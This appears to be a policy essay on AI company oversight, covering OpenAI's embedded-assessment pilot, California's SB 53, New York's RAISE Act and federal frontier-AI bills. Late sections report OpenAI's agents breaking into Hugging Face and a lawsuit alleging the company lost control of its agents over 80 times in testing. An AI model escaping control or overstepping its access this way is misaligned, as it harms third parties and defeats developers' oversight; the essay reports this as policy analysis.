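OpenAI's programme is more restrictive. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each reviews a limited subject. For example, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's internal alignment tests. The assessors publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

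Apollo Research, which will have six people at OpenAI for four months, has the clearest terms. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Apollo as saying that OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026) calls Apollo's right to describe the limits on its work an essential part of the agreement. Apollo can't publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal. The confirmation requirement protects OpenAI from mistaken or careless remarks, but makes it harder for employees to reveal through the assessors what the company would rather hide.

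Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access. Mowshowitz welcomed the programme and the choice of assessors but argued that the programme does not keep that promise, and safety researchers told NPR's Huo Jingnan (2026) much the same. By early December, Apollo was saying that OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to determine whether the models can act against users (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Stein-Perlman wanted auditors to get more information on request, and the pilot Apollo described falls well short of that.

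Stein-Perlman's doubt about auditing a single company is less pressing now that several companies accept some outside scrutiny and OpenAI has made its pledge in response to Anthropic's. But xAI, Microsoft and DeepSeek, the three lowest scorers in his July 2025 table, did not take part in METR's joint assessment.

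## Transparency laws: SB 53 and the RAISE Act

In *AI companies' policy advocacy (Sep 2025)*, written when SB 53 and the RAISE Act were close to becoming law, Stein-Perlman said his own impression was that the bills were "too weak to move the needle nontrivially". But he deferred to experts, and his overall view was that they would be "substantially good".

### Two verdicts on the same bills

An independent impression is what someone believes from their own reasoning alone. An all-things-considered view also takes into account what other people believe and how reliable they are. The two can differ without contradiction. A patient may see no need for an operation and still agree to it because several good surgeons recommend it.

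A legislator who trusted Stein-Perlman's choice of experts had some reason to vote for SB 53. But his deference to them doesn't show how the law would make AI safer, which parts matter most or how to improve them. He named neither the experts nor their arguments, so readers can't check either. Readers who already know that the experts like the bills could also count the same opinion twice, because his overall view mostly repeats theirs. His own impression is more useful as separate evidence, because he had spent well over a year reading what the companies publish.

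Stein-Perlman wrote that strong regulation was "not on the table" and that weak safety-relevant regulation was happening. He did not define either, but he evidently considered disclosure rules weak. He said Anthropic's policy recommendations sometimes included transparency standards but did not include "real regulation".

He was right that weak regulation was happening. Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29. The RAISE Act had passed both houses of New York's legislature in June by large majorities, and it became law in December despite an industry campaign. One group alone had spent at least $300,000 that year fighting AI regulation in the state, according to Transformer's *An intense battle over the RAISE Act is entering its final stretch*.

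### Where the companies stood

Stein-Perlman's post mainly records what the companies had said about these bills, preemption (a federal law overriding state laws), and SB 1047, an earlier California bill that went beyond disclosure. Newsom vetoed that bill in 2024. The table gives Stein-Perlman's account as of September 2025. A dash means he listed no position.

| Company | SB 1047 | SB 53 | RAISE Act | Preemption |
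|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Neutral on the final version | Supported it | Its policy lead was critical | Opposed it |
| OpenAI | Opposed it | Opposed it | – | Supported it |
| Google | Opposed it unless amended | – | Its trade groups opposed it | Supported it alongside a light federal framework |
| Meta | Opposed it, registering "Concerns" | Called it a step in the right direction, after it had passed the legislature | Its trade groups opposed it | Supported it |

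The Future of Life Institute's *Lobbying on AI safety regulations* (2025) supports part of this. It records that Google DeepMind opposed SB 1047, warning that requirements such as pre-release testing and state oversight could fragment regulation. It also records that industry groups with ties to the company opposed the RAISE Act. Stein-Perlman used only public information, but his impression was that the companies were even more hostile to regulation in private.

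He also accused OpenAI of dishonesty. He called its letter against SB 53 "wrong/deceitful" and said that the political advocacy of Chris Lehane, who leads its policy work, had been deceptive recently and in the past. He said that Leading the Future, a political fund involving Lehane and another OpenAI executive, would "presumably" be deceptive too. The post contains little argument for these charges.

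He thought Anthropic's advocacy was better for safety than its rivals', but that the company basically opposed regulation going beyond transparency. He thought transparency laws would do very little.

In a footnote on SB 1047, Stein-Perlman discussed Anthropic's letter to Newsom, which said that the final bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs". He thought many people had read this as more supportive than it was. He argued that if a bill is only slightly better than nothing, it may be right to reject it and aim for one with less downside, as Newsom did. The same reasoning could count against SB 53 if a nearly useless law took the place of a better one. He did not draw that conclusion, and the stronger proposals now in Congress suggest that the weak state laws have not hindered stronger legislation.

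### What SB 53 requires

SB 53 applies in full to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted that this exempted all but the largest developers, such as Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Smaller companies that have trained such a model have some of the same duties.

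The law is mostly about catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly as the risk that a model contributes to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The model must contribute by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading its developer's or user's control.

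*What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* explains that a large company must publish a framework describing how it approaches such risks, including the thresholds it uses, its security for model weights and its use of outside assessors. With each new model it must also publish a transparency report, much like a system card, that summarises the risk assessments and their results. The company may redact these documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety, but must justify the redactions.

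Other information goes only to the government. Every three months or so, a large company must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally. It must report a critical safety incident to the same office within 15 days. Public records laws don't apply to these incident reports, and the office publishes only anonymised totals once a year. This is similar to the confidential reporting to governments that Stein-Perlman and three co-authors described in a 2023 paper.

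Companies may not punish or silence covered employees who report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law. These employees can report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with power over the problem. Large companies must also give them an anonymous way to raise concerns. The law does not cover reports to journalists, so its protection is much narrower than the freedom to publish concerns that Stein-Perlman wanted in May 2024.

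A company also may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of the law, including a company's failure to follow its own framework.

### Enforceable promises that a company can rewrite

The best argument against Stein-Perlman's first impression is that SB 53 makes a company's own promises binding. When xAI broke the dishonesty limit in its framework in August 2025, the main consequence was bad publicity. If SB 53 had been in force and covered the model concerned, the attorney general could have sought a fine.

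But xAI could also have avoided the fine by raising the limit first. A company can change its framework at any time if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. ARI, an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, points out in *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) that SB 53 sets no minimum for what a company must promise. A company could say that it does essentially nothing about these risks because it thinks they are unimportant. ARI also warns that without a strong requirement for outside verification, the state might be able to enforce the law only in egregious cases. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2% of a covered company's annual revenue, though a company could commit several violations.

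Stein-Perlman thought the existing frameworks were barely better than nothing. A law that holds companies to poor promises can't achieve much until the promises improve. SB 53 also doesn't clearly address his main complaint about test results, because a company only has to summarise its assessments, and a summary can leave out the reasoning.

The rule against false statements could also make companies say less. One commenter under *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that it gives them a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk at all. Another replied that the good-faith exception would make violations hard to prove, and that companies have to publish their risk assessments anyway. The first commenter still worried about voluntary statements, such as interviews and blog posts. Stein-Perlman wanted companies to describe a plausible worst outcome from AI and its probability,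 and interviews and blog posts are natural places to do that, so the worry is relevant to him even if the effect is small.

Others have offered reasons for optimism, though there is no sign that his experts had these in mind. *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, by another forum writer, starts from much the same doubt as his, that neither law will do much on its own. The writer asks whether the laws are essentially symbolic, slightly useful by themselves, or groundwork for something later.

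The groundwork argument has at least two versions. Transformer suggested that published safety policies could help judges and juries decide what counts as reasonable care when someone sues an AI company. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi 2026) describes SB 53 as a way to gather evidence about AI risks to improve later laws. (People who worked on that report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI and California's Office of Emergency Services.) AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) also calls mandatory transparency the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. On all these accounts, most of the benefit comes later and depends on what courts and legislators do with the information. That could explain how a law with seemingly trivial requirements could still be substantially good.

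### What transparency costs a company

Companies oppose disclosure rules, which is odd if the rules are so weak. In the comments on Stein-Perlman's October 2024 list, two people disagreed about how burdensome such rules are.

The discussion started from the idea that people should be more sympathetic when a responsible company declines some burdensome form of transparency. One commenter agreed in principle but couldn't think of any transparency requirement that companies shouldn't adopt voluntarily. To this commenter, whistleblower systems seemed very easy to maintain, and reports on capabilities relevant to national security would mostly use information companies already planned to collect. The commenter thought the main downside for a company was that transparency made safety regulation more likely, and asked Stein-Perlman and Ryan Greenblatt to explain their disagreement.

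Another participant answered that the drawbacks depend on the type of transparency. Briefing one part of the government takes little staff time, but officials might respond in ways a company dislikes, for example by merging companies into a national programme to advance AI faster. Strong whistleblower rules could lead to leaks, whereas internal-only policies avoid that risk but have little power over the company. Public discussion of threats could hurt a company's reputation. Outside inspectors might disagree with the company about safety and cause trouble later. The first commenter replied that secrecy can also damage a reputation, and that the most relevant information, such as test results, wouldn't do much harm if it leaked. They still thought regulation was the main drawback, but were less sure.

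Stein-Perlman had made a similar point about whistleblowing in the list, but he doesn't appear to have replied to this question. SB 53 reduces some of the drawbacks they discussed. It directs whistleblowers to officials and managers, and keeps incident reports out of public records. It also binds the largest rivals equally, so complying doesn't put any of them at a disadvantage to the others. It can't remove the risk that officials will act on what they learn, but for anyone who wants safer AI, such action is much of the purpose of transparency.

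### The laws after the Hugging Face breach

The RAISE Act was weakened before it became law. *RTFB the RAISE Act*, a close reading of the version that passed in June 2025, called it mainly a transparency bill, but ARI noted that it also required companies to have reasonable safety protocols and cybersecurity. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after negotiating changes that brought it closer to SB 53, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027. Stein-Perlman gave his low first impression while the stronger version was awaiting her signature, so the changes, if anything, support his view. Illinois has since enacted a similar law.

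SB 53 had its first big test in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the attack did not meet the law's threshold for reporting. The law's definitions may explain why. Loss of control over a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury, and the agents stole code without hurting anyone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk.

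This strongly supports Stein-Perlman's first impression. The breach was the kind of warning that companies are supposed to pass on through incident reports, and a law written for frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report it. A lower reporting threshold would help, but it would not have made OpenAI notice the attack sooner. Ziosi also says that California will need to make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53 and the earlier SB 1047, told Pho that vetoing SB 1047 had been a mistake.

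California did act against OpenAI, using older laws. Attorney General Rob Bonta served an investigative subpoena in late September and sued on November 16. His office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance statutes, not SB 53, unsurprisingly, because SB 53 created no new liability for harm that AI systems cause.

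The complaint alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models without adequate safeguards while assuring the public that it kept strict control over them. *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight* (Barmann, 2026) reports that the complaint also alleges the company lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem that every major AI company has identified.

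The suit compares what OpenAI promised with what it did, which gives some support to the idea that public statements matter later in court. It also shows a drawback that neither commenter listed in 2024. The complaint cites OpenAI's own account of when it discovered the attack as evidence of poor monitoring, so lawyers at other companies may now advise saying less.

### Preemption and the new federal bills

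Congress could still preempt state AI laws, in which case SB 53 would not apply. In late 2025, supporters of preemption tried to rush it through in the annual defence bill, but Hashim judged in *Preemption isn't looking any better second time round* that the attempt had failed. An executive order in December set out to establish a national AI policy, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes states continuing to pass AI laws.

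The next attempt combined preemption with federal rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, proposed a draft that would have overridden state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). In July they introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would have set uniform national standards for transparency, audits and incident reports. By mid-September, House committees had approved eleven AI bills, but none had reached the floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026).

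By December there were three serious proposals on frontier AI, and none would preempt stronger state laws. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) calls this a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. Each proposal would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up a system for testing advanced models, and let the government block dangerous ones.

Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive and sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model. Both would leave testing to independent organisations. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would put government evaluators inside the companies and require models to meet government safety standards. It would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions against third parties. The government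 could also limit how fast a company's models improve and require meaningful human oversight, which would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

These proposals go far beyond SB 53, and strong regulation is now under consideration. Stein-Perlman's description of the politics in September 2025 may have been accurate then, but it is now out of date. The companies' opposition may also have softened. Barmann reports that OpenAI and Anthropic support a comprehensive AI bill before Congress, though that doesn't show they would accept the toughest of these proposals.

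Congress may not pass any of the three bills. The SAFE AI Act has one Republican backer, and the other two have none. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law. SB 53 probably did little to cause the change in Congress, since the public learned of the Hugging Face breach from the two companies and the press. But the state laws gave Congress working examples of required frameworks and incident reports, and the original FRONTIER Act included both.

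The White House has moved faster than Congress. Hashim and colleagues say the MONITOR Act would in effect formalise the administration's current approach to approving releases. A White House body called the SI Force has also given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Because this deadline applies to every frontier developer, it largely removes Stein-Perlman's doubt about auditing one company alone. However, a future administration could drop the requirement more easily than Congress could repeal a law.
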